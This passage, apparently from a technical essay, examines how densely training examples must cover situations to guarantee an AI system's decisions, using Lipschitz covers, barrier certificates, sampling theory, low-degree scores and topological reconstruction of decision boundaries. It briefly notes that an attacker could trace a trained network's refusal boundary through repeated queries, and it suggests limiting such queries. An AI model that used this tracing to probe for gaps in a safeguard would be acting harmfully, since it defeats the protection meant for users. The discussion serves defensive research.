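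A program can still leave out the wall, because the cart's velocity jumps to zero on impact and no finite L can bound a jump. The certified region also lies around the starting position and does not extend to the wall. With the wall at position 8, about 1.1 percent of random runs touch it, so the chance that all 40 runs miss it is about 63 percent. A program without the wall then passes the test perfectly. A planner using such a program drove the cart toward a large reward on the far side and got stuck against the wall in every episode. Its average score was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the same planner with the true dynamics.

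The certificate is valid, but only 1.9 percent of the misled planner's queries to the model fell in the box around the start, where Aguilar Martín measured the overlap. A planner searches for actions with high predicted rewards, so its search leads to places where the model overestimates them, much as an attacker looks for prompts on which a chatbot fails. Covering the situations that arise at random doesn't protect against the planner's search or the attacker's.

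Developers can treat jumps separately, but only if they know where the jumps are, as with a wall marked on a map. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) studies systems that combine smooth motion with sudden jumps, and it sets separate smoothness limits and data densities for the two.

### Covers in safety proofs for robots and vehicles

Control engineers have used these covers in proofs for years. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that prove properties of a system from limited data. It lists three main kinds of guarantee: those from Lipschitz continuity, statistical guarantees, and those that exploit known structure, such as an output that always rises with an input.

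Many of these proofs use a *barrier function*, which gives each state of a robot or vehicle a score that is positive in a safe set and negative around it. At every state, some available action must keep the score from falling too fast, and the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as the score does. A system that starts in the safe set can then stay there forever. It is hard to prove from finitely many samples that these conditions hold at infinitely many states.

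Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, solve this with the γ/L argument. They require a margin of γ at every sample and a spacing of at most γ/L, separately for the safe states, for a layer of unsafe states around them and for the condition on actions. In their two-dimensional example, every state in the safe region lies within 0.0167 of a sample. The margin for the safety score is 0.1, which allows a local Lipschitz constant of up to 6. The margin for the condition on actions is only 0.01, which allows a constant of up to 0.6. The safety score alone would permit wider gaps, so the condition on actions determines how densely they have to sample.

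The undecided band is wide in this example. The score has to rise gradually from −0.3 in the unsafe layer to 0.1 at the safe samples, so Robey and colleagues drop the safety margin for samples near the edge. Their samples fill a ring with radii from about 0.13 to 0.47, but the set they certify as safe is a ring from about 0.23 to 0.40, with roughly half the area. In simulation, the controller also brought the system back to the safe set from starting points well outside the sampled ring, which the proof did not guarantee.

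They computed the constants for the check from the slope at each sample. The theorem needs the steepest slope anywhere in the sample's neighborhood, which could be larger, so the check is not quite a full proof. The number of samples needed also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Another of their examples, in which two aircraft avoid each other, has six coordinates. At the spacing of the two-dimensional example, a grid over a six-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 would need 729 million samples. Robey and colleagues acknowledge this growth and argue that expert demonstrations help by limiting the samples to the part of the space where good behavior takes place.

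A related method certifies stability with a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity that must keep falling until the system settles. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, train such a function for robot arms. To extend the check from random samples to a whole region, they add an allowance for the states in between. With N samples in d dimensions, the allowance is proportional to N^(−1/(d + 2)). Even a two-joint arm has d = 10, so halving the allowance takes 4,096 (2^12) times as many samples.

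Cirrincione and Fagiolini consider 10,000 to 100,000 samples per training update enough for a meaningful bound. That seems optimistic, because at 95 percent confidence, going from 10,000 samples to 100,000 lowers the factor in their formula only from 0.51 to 0.42. This factor multiplies a number that grows with the Lipschitz constant and the width of the region, and they cautiously estimate that the steepness of the Lyapunov function can reach about 600.

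Later work tries to use fewer samples. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025) call dense covers arguably the most popular way to get a non-probabilistic guarantee in a single step. Their alternative connects the samples into triangles and learns a barrier function that is linear on each one. The allowance for unseen states then depends on the size of each triangle, so the samples can be sparse wherever the conditions hold by a wide margin. They demonstrated the method on two-dimensional systems.

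Covering less space also saves samples. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a controller that already has a valid barrier function and then adds an obstacle. The method keeps the old proof outside a box around the obstacle and checks the new conditions on a grid inside it, assuming that the system, the controller and the barrier function all have finite Lipschitz constants. At a fixed spacing in d dimensions, a box half as wide needs 1/2^d as many grid points. The repair worked in every case tested and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired controllers earned about 16 percent less reward than the originals.

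## Exact reconstruction: frequency limits and rules with few interacting factors

A Lipschitz constant usually leaves a range of possible scores between examples. Sampling theory, which engineers developed for signals such as sound, uses a stronger assumption to narrow that range to a single value at every point. It treats a function as a sum of waves and assumes that none of them has a frequency above some limit B, called the *band limit*. A similar result holds for situations described by yes-or-no features, if only a few features interact at a time.

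### Recovering a signal from its samples

According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, if a signal contains no frequency above B, samples spaced more closely than 1/(2B) determine it completely. If the spacing is T, the signal's value at x is the sum, over all whole numbers n, of

f(nT) · sinc((x − nT)/T), where sinc(u) = sin(πu)/(πu) and sinc(0) = 1.

Each term equals its own sample at nT and is zero at all the other sample points, so the sum matches every sample, and no other signal within the band limit does.

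If the samples are too far apart, a fast wave can pass through the same points as a slow one, which engineers call *aliasing*. At a spacing of 1/8, the theorem covers frequencies below 4. Sine waves of frequency 1 and 9 agree at every sample because the faster wave completes one extra cycle between each sample and the next. Halfway between samples, the two waves have opposite values. If the target score is the fast wave and the network has learned the slow one, the network's decisions are right at every example and wrong at every midpoint. Even infinitely many samples at the same spacing would not reveal the error.

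The five examples on the line are 0.2 apart, which is close enough only for frequencies below 2.5. The wave cos(5πx) has a frequency of exactly 2.5 and is zero at all five examples. Subtracting it from the straight-line score raises the score at 0.2 from −0.8 to 0.2, which flips the decision there.

Samples must be dense however cleverly they are placed. Henry Landau proved this in the 1960s, and *Landau's necessary density conditions for LCA groups* (Gröchenig, Kutyniok and Seip, 2008) restates the result for d dimensions. Stable recovery, in which small errors in the samples cause only small errors in the result, requires a minimum number of samples per unit volume, averaged over large regions. This minimum equals the volume of the set of frequencies the function may contain. If the frequency along each coordinate can be anything from −B to B, the minimum is (2B)^d.

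With B = 2, that is four samples per unit length on a line and 4^10, about a million, per unit volume in ten dimensions. Doubling B multiplies the ten-dimensional figure by 1,024, as doubling the Lipschitz constant did. A band limit therefore makes recovery exact, but high dimensions still require impractically many samples. If the limit is stricter, so that no wave in any direction, including diagonals, has a frequency above 2, Landau's minimum in ten dimensions falls to about 2,600 samples per unit volume, though a square grid still needs about a million.

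### Finitely many samples

The theorem assumes infinitely many samples, extending endlessly in both directions. With finitely many, a band limit alone guarantees nothing about the values between them. *Black Holes, Bandwidths and Beethoven* proves that, however low the band limit, some signal within it passes through any finite set of chosen points. A score with almost no high frequencies could match all five examples on the line and still take any value at 0.2. Such signals need enormous swings elsewhere. *Superoscillations* (2021) explains that their total energy (the squared signal added up over the whole line) grows exponentially with the number of fast oscillations. Limiting the energy as well as the frequency therefore restores a guarantee.

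Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Rates for Optimal Recovery of Bandlimited Functions from Localized Oversampling*, calculated how good that guarantee can be in one dimension. They studied the largest possible error between two neighboring samples when the n nearest samples on each side are known, for signals sampled at whole numbers with a total energy of at most 1. At twice the minimum sampling rate, each additional sample per side divides the error by about six, and ten per side bring it below one ten-millionth. At exactly the minimum rate, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many samples.

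Predicting the signal beyond the last sample is much harder. With 20 samples taken at twice the minimum rate, all on one side of the predicted point, the worst-case error within one spacing of the last sample is between 0.0007 and 0.003. At the minimum rate, the worst-case error is 1, the signal's maximum size, regardless of the number of samples.

These figures assume perfect measurements. The method that achieves the smallest error involves equations so sensitive to small changes that Huang and Zhang consider it computationally intractable. They leave open whether a numerically stable formula of the usual kind can match its accuracy. Errors in human labels are far larger than rounding errors, so a developer could not expect to recover the target score exactly even if it had a known band limit.

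### Why decisions have no band limit

A band-limited function is so smooth that its values on any short stretch determine it everywhere, so if it is constant on one stretch, it is constant everywhere. A decision that stays at "answer" for a while and then jumps to "refuse" is therefore not band-limited. Suppose the right decision alternates regularly between +1 for refusing and −1 for answering, completing one cycle per unit of distance. Written as a sum of waves, it contains infinitely many frequencies (1, 3, 5, ...), with strengths proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5, .... No spacing between examples is close enough to capture all of them. The jump could be anywhere between two neighboring examples with different right answers.

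Much of the theory still applies if the trainers sample a smooth score instead, such as a graded judgment of how harmful each request is. If they can reconstruct a band-limited score to within η everywhere, the decision is right wherever the true score is more than η from zero. However, the labels have to be numbers. The waves sin(2πx − 0.1) and sin(2πx − 0.3) both have frequency 1 and have the same sign at every multiple of 1/8, so yes-or-no labels at that spacing cannot distinguish them. But the first wave turns positive at about x = 0.016 and the second at about x = 0.048, so the right decision differs between those points.

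The trainers also can't get a suitable score from yes-or-no answers by measuring the distance to the nearest situation with the opposite answer. That score satisfies a Lipschitz limit, but it generally has a kink wherever two parts of the decision boundary are equally near, and a band-limited function has no kinks. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, generally have kinks too.

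Zou and Jacob (2020), in *Recovery of surfaces and functions in high dimensions*, assume that a surface is the set of points where some band-limited function is zero, and recover the surface from samples on it. A decision boundary could be such a surface even though the decision jumps there, so this assumption is more likely to hold than a band limit on the decision itself.

### Attempts to size training sets with sampling theory

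Researchers have long tried to calculate training set size this way. Malinowski, Zurada and Aronhime, in *Minimal training set size estimation for neural network-based function approximation*, used a generalized Nyquist theorem to choose the number of examples for a two-layer network. Jiang (2019) went further in *A New Perspective on Machine Learning*, claiming that all practical learning tasks can be solved perfectly with enough data because physical processes are band-limited. That argument is weak for alignment because even if the sound of a spoken request is band-limited, the right answer may still change abruptly from one request to another.

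Jiang also allows *approximately* band-limited targets, whose energy above a frequency B shrinks to zero as B grows. This condition rules out almost nothing, since every function with finite energy meets it, even one that jumps. Requiring it of the network would not guarantee correct behavior between the examples, because a score made of narrow spikes at the examples has finite energy and fits them perfectly but can be wrong almost everywhere else.

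For strictly band-limited targets, Jiang gives an explicit bound on the average squared error, but it requires many examples even when the target is very smooth. For a target with ten coordinates that each run from −1 to 1, and which completes less than a third of a cycle across that range, the bound falls below the error from always predicting zero only when there are enough examples to fit a polynomial of degree 24, about 131 million.

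Later work has stated its conditions more carefully. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) offers only a conjecture that some finite "Nyquist" number of random examples allows perfect reconstruction. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2023) treated training as signal recovery and concluded that the smallest sufficient training set for a band-limited task corresponds to sampling above the Nyquist rate. In *Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples*, Neuman, Lerma Pineda and colleagues (2025) proved a recovery theorem for random, noisy samples, in which the average error is at most proportional to the noise plus the error of the best available approximation. They extended it to deep networks, but only in one to three dimensions and with some of the network's layers set in advance. The number of samples the theorem requires also rises extremely fast, and is already more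 than 25 billion with ten basic wave shapes and the lowest bandwidth covered. The theorem probably overstates the need, since errors fell as samples were added in their one- and two-dimensional experiments, but it still gives no usable figure for a system with many inputs.

A yes-or-no labeling can have a band limit if the set of situations is finite and known. *A Sampling Theory Perspective of Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) links similar items in a collection and defines frequency by how sharply a labeling varies across the links. A labeling with low enough bandwidth can be recovered from a few labeled items. This suits a developer labeling a fixed archive of requests but does not cover requests that arrive later.

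### Scores with few interacting features

Suppose that 30 yes-or-no features describe each request, such as whether it names a dangerous chemical or asks for step-by-step instructions. They allow 2^30 combinations, about 1.07 billion. Any score on these combinations is a sum of terms, each of which multiplies a coefficient by the values of some of the features. The *degree* of the score is the largest number of features in any one term. If the degree is at most k, the number of coefficients is

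1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, k),

where n is the number of features and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of them. For 30 features and k = 2, this is 1 + 30 + 435 = 466.

The trainers can find all 466 coefficients from 466 well-chosen examples: the request with none of the features, the 30 with exactly one, and the 435 with exactly two. For three features A, B and C, the score of a request with all three is then

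f(AB) + f(AC) + f(BC) − f(A) − f(B) − f(C) + f(none).

If the pairs score 0.8, −0.6 and −0.7, the single features score −0.6, −0.8 and −0.9, and the score with no features is −1, the result is 0.8, so the system should refuse, and nobody had to label that request to find this out. If the assumption holds and the labels are exact, 466 examples determine the right decision in all 1.07 billion situations, including rare ones.

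The features have to capture everything that matters. If two requests share all 30 features but deserve different answers, any score built from those features will be wrong about at least one of them. *Support-Sensitive Bohnenblust-Hille Inequalities and Local Invariants on Hamming Schemes* (2026) extends the theory from yes-or-no features to features with more values. With 30 features of five values each, and interactions between at most two features, there are 7,081 coefficients for about 10^21 situations.

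Small labeling errors can produce large errors in the predicted score. To predict the score of a request with all 30 features, the trainers add and subtract the 466 labels, multiplied by weights whose sizes total 1,681, so an error of 0.01 in each label could add up to an error of almost 17. *SPEX* (2025), which describes a method for finding which parts of a prompt interact in a language model, notes the same problem with terms that are active only when all their features are present. The trainers can avoid this by coding yes and no as +1 and −1. Each coefficient is then the average, over all combinations, of the score times the product of the features in that term, and the trainers can estimate it from random examples.

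### How many random examples are enough

The classical Low-Degree Algorithm estimates every coefficient in this way. *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) quotes a formula for the number of random examples the algorithm requires. With 30 features, k = 2 and all scores between −1 and 1, the formula gives about 1.9 million examples for an average squared error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence.

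Eskenazis and Ivanisvili reduced the growth in the number of examples needed from n^k to log n, where n is the number of features. An inequality from the 1930s implies that a bounded score of low degree has few large coefficients, however many features there are. Their method estimates all the coefficients from the same examples, keeps the large ones and sets the rest to zero. Going from 30 features to a million multiplies the number of examples needed by 2.6, compared with more than three billion under the older formula. They also proved that some growth with log n is unavoidable, since no method can tell which of two features matters if they match in every example.

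Their result does not help with 30 features because its constants are so large. For the same accuracy, their formula requires at least 76 billion examples, about 71 times the number of situations. It becomes competitive only with thousands of features. Two papers from September 2026 lowered one of the constants. *Polynomial growth of Bohnenblust–Hille constants on the Hamming cube* (Ivanisvili, 2026) showed that it grows no faster than a power of the degree, and *An $m^{2.943}$ Bohnenblust–Hille Bound on the Boolean Cube* (Slote, Tseng and Volberg, 2026) reduced that power from 27 to 2.943. This helps at high degrees, but the number of examples still grows as 1/ε^(k + 1), where ε is the allowed squared error.

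Both methods guarantee the average error over equally likely combinations of features, whereas in real requests some features nearly always occur together. For low degrees, a small enough average error also limits the worst error. If the true and estimated scores both have at most 466 terms, the error in any situation is at most √466, about 21.6, times the root-mean-square error. To guarantee an error below 0.5 everywhere, the average squared error must be below about 0.0005, which takes roughly 35 million random examples by the classical formula. The decision is then right in every situation where the true score is at least 0.5 from zero.

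### One exception with many conditions

As with band limits, the assumption is far more plausible for a score than for a decision. By a classical theorem, a yes-or-no rule of degree k can depend on at most k·2^(k − 1) features, and *A tighter bound on the number of relevant variables* (Wellens, 2019) lowers this limit for high degrees. For k = 2 the limit is four, so a decision of degree 2 would ignore at least 26 of the 30 features. A score that counts warning signs has degree 1 and can use all 30, but the trainers again have to supply graded scores, not just yes-or-no labels.

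A single exception can break the assumption for the score too. Suppose the right score is −1 everywhere except at one combination of all 30 features, where it is +1. Written as a sum of terms, the exception spreads evenly over all 2^30 terms, and the 466 terms with at most two features contain almost none of it. At the exceptional combination, the best score of degree 2 is still within one millionth of −1, so the system answers a request it should refuse. The average squared error is only about 4 in a billion, so this failure would barely affect a guarantee about average error.

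The number of coefficients grows quickly as more features are allowed to interact. An exception that depends on three features requires k = 3 and 4,526 coefficients, one that depends on five requires 174,437, and one that depends on ten requires 53 million. Testing every pair or triple of factors has the same limit, because it can miss a failure that needs one more factor. Research cited in *ProxySPEX* (2025) indicates that language models often behave like low-degree functions, but this does not help, because a network with that tendency is likely to miss the exception as well.

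If the trainers know about an exception, they can add one term for it and estimate one more coefficient.

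## Recovering the shape of the boundary between permitted and forbidden cases

Band limits and limits on interacting features suit scores better than yes-or-no decisions. For those decisions, geometric reconstruction requires a boundary that does not bend too sharply or enclose gaps that are too thin. A finite set of labeled examples can then show how many separate permitted regions exist and how many forbidden holes they contain, including exceptions nobody knew about.

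### Thin corridors and sharp bends

Situations can be drawn as points on a sheet of paper, with permitted ones in white and forbidden ones in gray. In this example, a narrow gray corridor of width w runs across the white area. Each point on the corridor's center line is equally close to the white on both sides. The *medial axis* of the white region consists of all such points, which have more than one nearest point in the region. The *reach* of the region is its distance from the medial axis. Since the corridor's center line is w/2 from the white, the reach is at most w/2. A round gray hole of diameter w also limits the reach to at most w/2, because its center is equally far from every point on its rim.

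The boundary line also has a reach. The reach of a circle, for example, is its radius. The medial axis runs on both sides of the line, so thin white strips reduce the boundary's reach as much as thin gray ones.

### Drawing balls around the examples

We can reconstruct a shape from examples that lie on it by drawing a ball of the same radius around each example and taking the union of the balls. The union breaks into scattered pieces if the radius is too small, and it fills in the shape's holes and corridors if the radius is too large.

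Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2008), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, proved that a safe radius for the balls drawn around the examples exists if the examples are dense enough. If every point of the shape is within ε/2 of an example, and ε is less than √(3/5) times the reach, then the union of the balls of radius ε can shrink continuously onto the shape without tearing or closing a hole. This allows gaps of up to about 0.387 times the reach, measured from a point of the shape to its nearest example.

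The theorem covers smooth shapes without edges, such as a circle or the surface of a ball, so it applies to a smooth boundary line but not to a solid white region. *Tight Bounds for the Learning of Homotopy* (Attali, Dal Poz Kouřimská and colleagues, 2022) extends it to every closed and bounded set with a positive reach, including solid regions. For such sets, δ can be as large as √2 − 1, or about 0.414, times the reach. For smooth shapes without edges, it can be as large as 2 − √2, or about 0.586, times the reach. A circle needs nine evenly spaced examples under the older condition and six under the new one.

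Some examples may lie slightly outside the region, for instance because a labeler marked a forbidden request near the edge as permitted. If no example is more than ν outside, the condition for general sets becomes

δ + √2·ν ≤ (√2 − 1) × reach.

If ν equals δ, neither can exceed 0.172 times the reach. A single mislabeled request in the middle of a corridor breaks the condition.

Attali and colleagues also proved that nobody can improve this condition in two or more dimensions. They built a set of gray-centered rings and a sample that just misses the condition. No ball radius gives the right shape, because as the balls grow, a false hole in one ring closes just as another opens in the next.

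### What "the same shape" means

The theorems guarantee that the union has the same *homology* as the shape, meaning the same number of pieces, holes and cavities. These counts are called the *Betti numbers*. A white region cut in two by a corridor has two pieces and no holes, while one that surrounds a single gray exception has one piece and one hole.

A computer can calculate the counts by linking the examples. It draws a line between two examples if their balls overlap, fills in the triangle between three if all three balls share a point, and so on in higher dimensions. The result, called a *Čech complex*, has the same Betti numbers as the union of balls, and the computer can find them with linear algebra.

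Betti numbers don't measure size or position. An exception that covers half the sheet and a tiny one both count as one hole.

### Finding an exception of a given width

Suppose the situations fill a square with sides of length 1, and all are permitted except those in a round hole of diameter w = 0.1, well away from the edges. The trainers do not know the hole exists.

For an example to be sure to fall inside the hole, every situation must be within w/2 = 0.05 of an example, because the example nearest the hole's center then lies inside it. A 15 × 15 square grid of examples achieves this. For the examples to reveal the shape of the permitted region, every permitted situation must be within 0.414 × 0.05, or about 0.021, of a *permitted* example. The examples nearest a situation on the rim may be forbidden, so a grid placed without knowledge of the hole needs about half the spacing that this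 distance suggests.

| Grid | Examples | What the trainers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 100 | Possibly nothing, since every example may be permitted |
| 15 × 15 | 225 | An exception exists |
| 69 × 69 | 4,761 | The permitted region is one piece with one hole |

On the 10 × 10 grid, the forbidden hole can be centered exactly between four examples, each 0.071 from its center, so that all 100 examples are labeled "permitted". With balls of radius 0.06, the union has 81 gaps, one between every four neighboring examples, and the gap at the real hole looks just like the other 80. With balls of radius 0.08, all 81 gaps close, and the trainers conclude that everything is permitted.

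The finest grid guarantees the right answer only under the trainers' assumption that the boundary's reach is at least 0.05. Statisticians can estimate reach from samples, but an exception that falls between all the examples won't affect the estimate.

### Random examples on the shape

Niyogi and colleagues also calculated how many random examples are enough. If the examples fall evenly over a smooth shape and the ball radius ε is less than half the reach, the union has the right homology with probability above 1 − η when the number of examples exceeds

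β₁·(ln β₂ + ln(1/η)).

Here β₁ is roughly the number of patches of radius ε/4 needed to equal the shape's total volume, and β₂ is the same number for radius ε/8. For a circle, with ε at half the reach, β₁ is about 25 and β₂ is about 50. At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 175 random examples, compared with six planned ones.

No method can do much better as the reach shrinks. *Tight Lower Bounds for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Rinaldo and colleagues, 2013) compares a shape made of many small spheres, each with a radius equal to the reach τ, with the same shape missing one sphere. Unless the sample contains a point from every sphere, it could have come from either shape. The number of spheres grows as 1/τ^d, where d is the dimension of the shape, and the number of random examples needed to hit them all grows as (1/τ^d)·ln(1/τ^d). With 100 spheres, that is about 760 examples for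 95 percent confidence. Trainers face the same problem with an unknown exception, which they can rule out only by sampling every place it could be.

### Boundaries with corners

Many rules have boundaries with corners. For example, if a request is forbidden whenever its hazard and its level of detail both exceed a threshold, the forbidden region has a square corner that juts into the permitted one. Forbidden points on the line that bisects the corner have two nearest permitted points, however close they are to the tip, so the medial axis touches the permitted region and that region's reach is zero. *Vietoris-Rips Complexes also Provide Topologically Correct Reconstructions of Sampled Shapes* explains that conditions based on reach are unsuitable for such shapes. Corners of the permitted region that jut into the forbidden one do not make the reach zero.

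Chazal, Cohen-Steiner and Lieutier addressed this in *A Sampling Theory for Compact Sets in Euclidean Space* with a weaker measure, the *μ-reach*. It depends on a ratio defined for each point x outside the shape. If we take the smallest ball containing the points of the shape nearest to x, the ratio is the distance from x to the ball's center divided by the distance from x to the shape. The ratio is 1 if x has a single nearest point, and 0 if x is at the ball's center, as it is midway between two parallel walls. The μ-reach is the smallest distance from the shape at which the ratio falls below a chosen μ. With μ = 1, it is the ordinary reach.

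On the bisecting line of a forbidden corner with angle α, the gradient of the distance function has length sin(α/2), which is about 0.71 for a right angle. With μ set to that value, the corner no longer reduces the μ-reach to zero, but a corridor still limits it. If the sample and the shape are within ε of each other, a theorem in *Stability of Curvature Measures* (2008) guarantees that the union of balls keeps the same topology for every radius between 4ε/μ² and the μ-reach minus 3ε. This interval exists only if ε is less than 1/11 of the μ-reach for right-angled corners, or less than about 1/136 of it for a forbidden spike of 20 degrees.

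This covers a large class of shapes. *Persistence Diagram Estimation* (2024) notes that any closed and bounded shape can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one with a positive μ-reach for some μ. But the approximation may blunt the feature that matters. *Topological Stability and Latschev-type Reconstruction Theorems for Spaces of Curvature Bounded Above* (2024) shows with a star-shaped example that the μ-reach can be zero for every μ. This happens when a forbidden spike narrows to a cusp, because its sides become parallel at the tip, and no finite spacing then satisfies the condition.

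### When the examples lie on either side of the boundary

To reconstruct the boundary, the trainers would need examples on it, and they almost never have any. A request lies on the boundary only if refusing and answering are equally right. Ordinary examples lie to one side or the other, often far away. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Singh and colleagues, 2011) proved that no method can reliably recover a shape's homology, however many examples there are, if they are spread evenly through a band that extends at least twice the reach to either side of the shape. The trainers therefore have to use the labels to pick out the examples near the boundary.

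*Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) recovers the boundary's shape with a *labeled Čech complex*. The method keeps only the permitted examples that have a forbidden example within a distance γ. These must be close to the boundary, since the right decision changes within γ of them. The method then draws balls of radius ε around these examples, links them as in an ordinary Čech complex, and counts the pieces and holes. It uses the forbidden examples only to decide which permitted ones to keep.

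Reconstructing the permitted and forbidden examples separately would not give the same result, because either group can have gaps where there are no data. In a counterexample from Ramamurthy and colleagues, one class forms a single piece without holes and the other forms two pieces with two holes, but the boundary between them is a single loop.

The guarantee depends on the reach τ of the boundary and on the *overlap*, the zone in which a random example could carry either label. Li, Dasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning*, state the condition in terms of the sum of two distances. If the overlap extends at most a distance v from the boundary, v + γ must be less than 0.172τ. Both classes must also have some probability of producing examples near every point of the boundary. Let m be the smallest probability that a random example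 belongs to a given class and falls within γ/4 of a given boundary point, and let N be the number of balls of radius γ/4 needed to cover the boundary. For a suitable ε, the complex has the right homology with probability above 1 − η if the number of random labeled examples exceeds

(1/m)·(ln(2N) + ln(1/η)).

For the round exception of diameter 0.1, τ is 0.05. If the examples are drawn uniformly at random from the square and the labels are exact (v = 0), γ can be almost 0.0086, N is 74 and m is about 7 in a million. The bound is about 1.1 million labeled examples at 95 percent confidence, whereas the grid that recovered the permitted region needed 4,761. Most of the difference arises because random examples have to land in tiny patches on both sides of the boundary, all the way around it. The bound gives a sufficient number of examples, so fewer may work in practice.

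If the data leave an empty strip around the boundary, m is zero and the bound is infinite. This is a risk in alignment training, where developers often write clearly harmful and clearly harmless examples but few in between.

Checking whether many balls share a common point is also slow, so Ramamurthy and colleagues used a complex that needs only the distances between pairs of examples. They tested it on artificial data whose boundary consisted of 25 circles in five sizes. When they used one distance threshold for all examples, circles of different sizes appeared at different thresholds. When they scaled the threshold to the distance between nearby examples of opposite classes, all 25 appeared at about the same setting. The recovery theorem does not cover these faster versions.

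### Choosing which examples to label

Labeling requests carefully usually takes much more work than collecting them. Only examples near the boundary enter the complex, so Li and colleagues try to focus their labeling there.

One method links every unlabeled example to its close neighbors and obtains labels for randomly chosen examples until two of the labels differ. It then finds the shortest chain of links between two examples with opposite labels and obtains a label for the example in the middle. Whichever label that is, one half of the chain still has opposite labels at its ends, so the method keeps halving until it reaches two linked neighbors whose labels differ. It removes the link between them and looks for the next shortest chain. When no chain connects opposite labels, it returns to labeling randomly chosen examples.

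Each search takes few labels, because a chain through a million examples needs only about 20 halvings. For the round exception, the theorem requires about 1.2 million unlabeled examples, and about 6,500 of them would lie within γ of the boundary. Each of these needs up to 22 labels, and about 1,100 random examples are labeled as well, so the total is at most about 145,000 labels, roughly an eighth of the number for random labeling. Li and colleagues found that the calculated reduction in labels grows as the reach and the overlap shrink, because a smaller share of the examples lies near the boundary. But a smaller reach also raises the total number of labels. As the overlap approaches 0.172τ, the permitted γ falls to zero and the number of examples grows without limit.

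In a test with 2,000 artificial examples around two circles, the method recovered the homology perfectly with half of the labels, and its error fell faster than with random labeling. Results on real data were more mixed. Li and colleagues labeled 15 percent of a pool of examples to estimate the boundary, then compared small neural networks with one to six layers and chose the one whose boundary had the most similar topology. On banknote data, the chosen network had an error rate of 43 percent with random labeling and 11 to 43 percent with the new method, depending on how many neighbors each example was linked to. On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 8, the error rate was 2.0 percent with random labeling and 1.5 to 3.9 percent with the new method. The advantage faded as the share of labeled examples rose.

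Halving also cannot find an exception until a random label lands in it. The round hole covers 0.8 percent of the square, so by the 3/n rule it takes about 380 random labels to hit it with 95 percent confidence. An exception that makes up one in a million requests would take about 3 million. Adaptive labeling is therefore a poor way to discover rare exceptions, though it traces known ones well.

Someone who can query a trained network can trace its boundary in the same way. Li and colleagues warn that this could help attackers and suggest stopping users from making many consecutive queries near the boundary.

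### The right shape with the wrong decisions

A network's boundary can have exactly the right topology even if the network gets every case wrong. If it refuses every permitted request and answers every forbidden one, its boundary is identical to the correct one. Less extreme mismatches between topology and behavior are also common. Ramamurthy and colleagues scored the boundaries of digit classifiers by adding up the number of separate pieces over a range of scales. The classifier that separates 0 from 4 and the one that separates 6 from 9 both scored 388.

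Using the union of balls as the rule would also be unsafe. In the example with the round hole, the widest permissible spacing requires balls of radius 0.035 around the permitted examples, and these can extend that far into the hole, whose radius is 0.05. The union still correctly has one hole, but it may cover up to 91 percent of the forbidden situations.

A limit on reach does give correct decisions away from the boundary, by a shorter argument that does not involve counting holes. Suppose the boundary has a reach greater than δ and the examples, whatever their labels, form a δ-cover. Take a situation x and suppose that every example within 2δ of it is permitted. If x were forbidden, the reach would leave room for a ball of radius δ that contains x and lies entirely in the forbidden region. The center of that ball is within δ of some example, which must lie in the ball and so be forbidden.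 But that example is at most 2δ from x, which contradicts the assumption. So x is permitted, and the same argument works with the labels reversed. (Near the outer edge of the situation space, the ball may not fit, and the argument needs more care.)

On the 69 × 69 grid, 2δ is about 0.02, so the labels settle every situation in the square except those within about 0.02 of the hole's rim. These make up at most 1.3 percent of the square, but only the central 35 percent of the hole is sure to be settled. On the 15 × 15 grid, which is just fine enough to hit the hole, 2δ is larger than the hole's radius, so the labels may not settle any situation in the hole.

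The network's own boundary must also have a reach greater than δ, just as a Lipschitz limit must hold separately for the network. If it does, and the network is right at every example, the network makes the right decision in every settled situation.

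## Guaranteeing behavior just off the training data

On the sheet of paper, permitted and forbidden situations together filled the whole space, but realistic inputs usually fill almost none of the space of possible inputs. A color photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and nearly every random choice of values for them looks like noise. But a system can receive inputs that lie slightly outside the realistic ones, for instance if someone changes every pixel of a photograph a little. *Adversarial examples* are inputs altered in this way so that a network gets them wrong, even though a person would hardly notice the change.

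Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) applied methods from surface reconstruction to this problem in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. They calculated how densely the training examples must cover the realistic inputs for a classifier to be right about those inputs and everything close to them.

### The tube around the data

This analysis models each class of data as a smooth shape with k dimensions in a space with d coordinates. The *intrinsic dimension* k is the number of independent directions in which realistic inputs vary. The *codimension*, d − k, is the number of independent directions perpendicular to the shape. A wire in a room has intrinsic dimension 1 and codimension 2.

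The *decision axis* is the set of points equally near to two classes, with no other data nearer. Let r be the smallest distance from the data to this axis. Unlike the medial axis, the decision axis excludes points equally near to two parts of the same class, so a class can bend sharply or fold back on itself without making r smaller.

The *tube* of radius ε contains every point within ε of the data. It has all d dimensions, even if the data have fewer. The aim is to give every point in the tube the label of the nearby data, for some ε smaller than r. This is possible only if a gap containing no realistic inputs separates the classes. On the sheet of paper, the permitted region touched the forbidden one, so r was zero.

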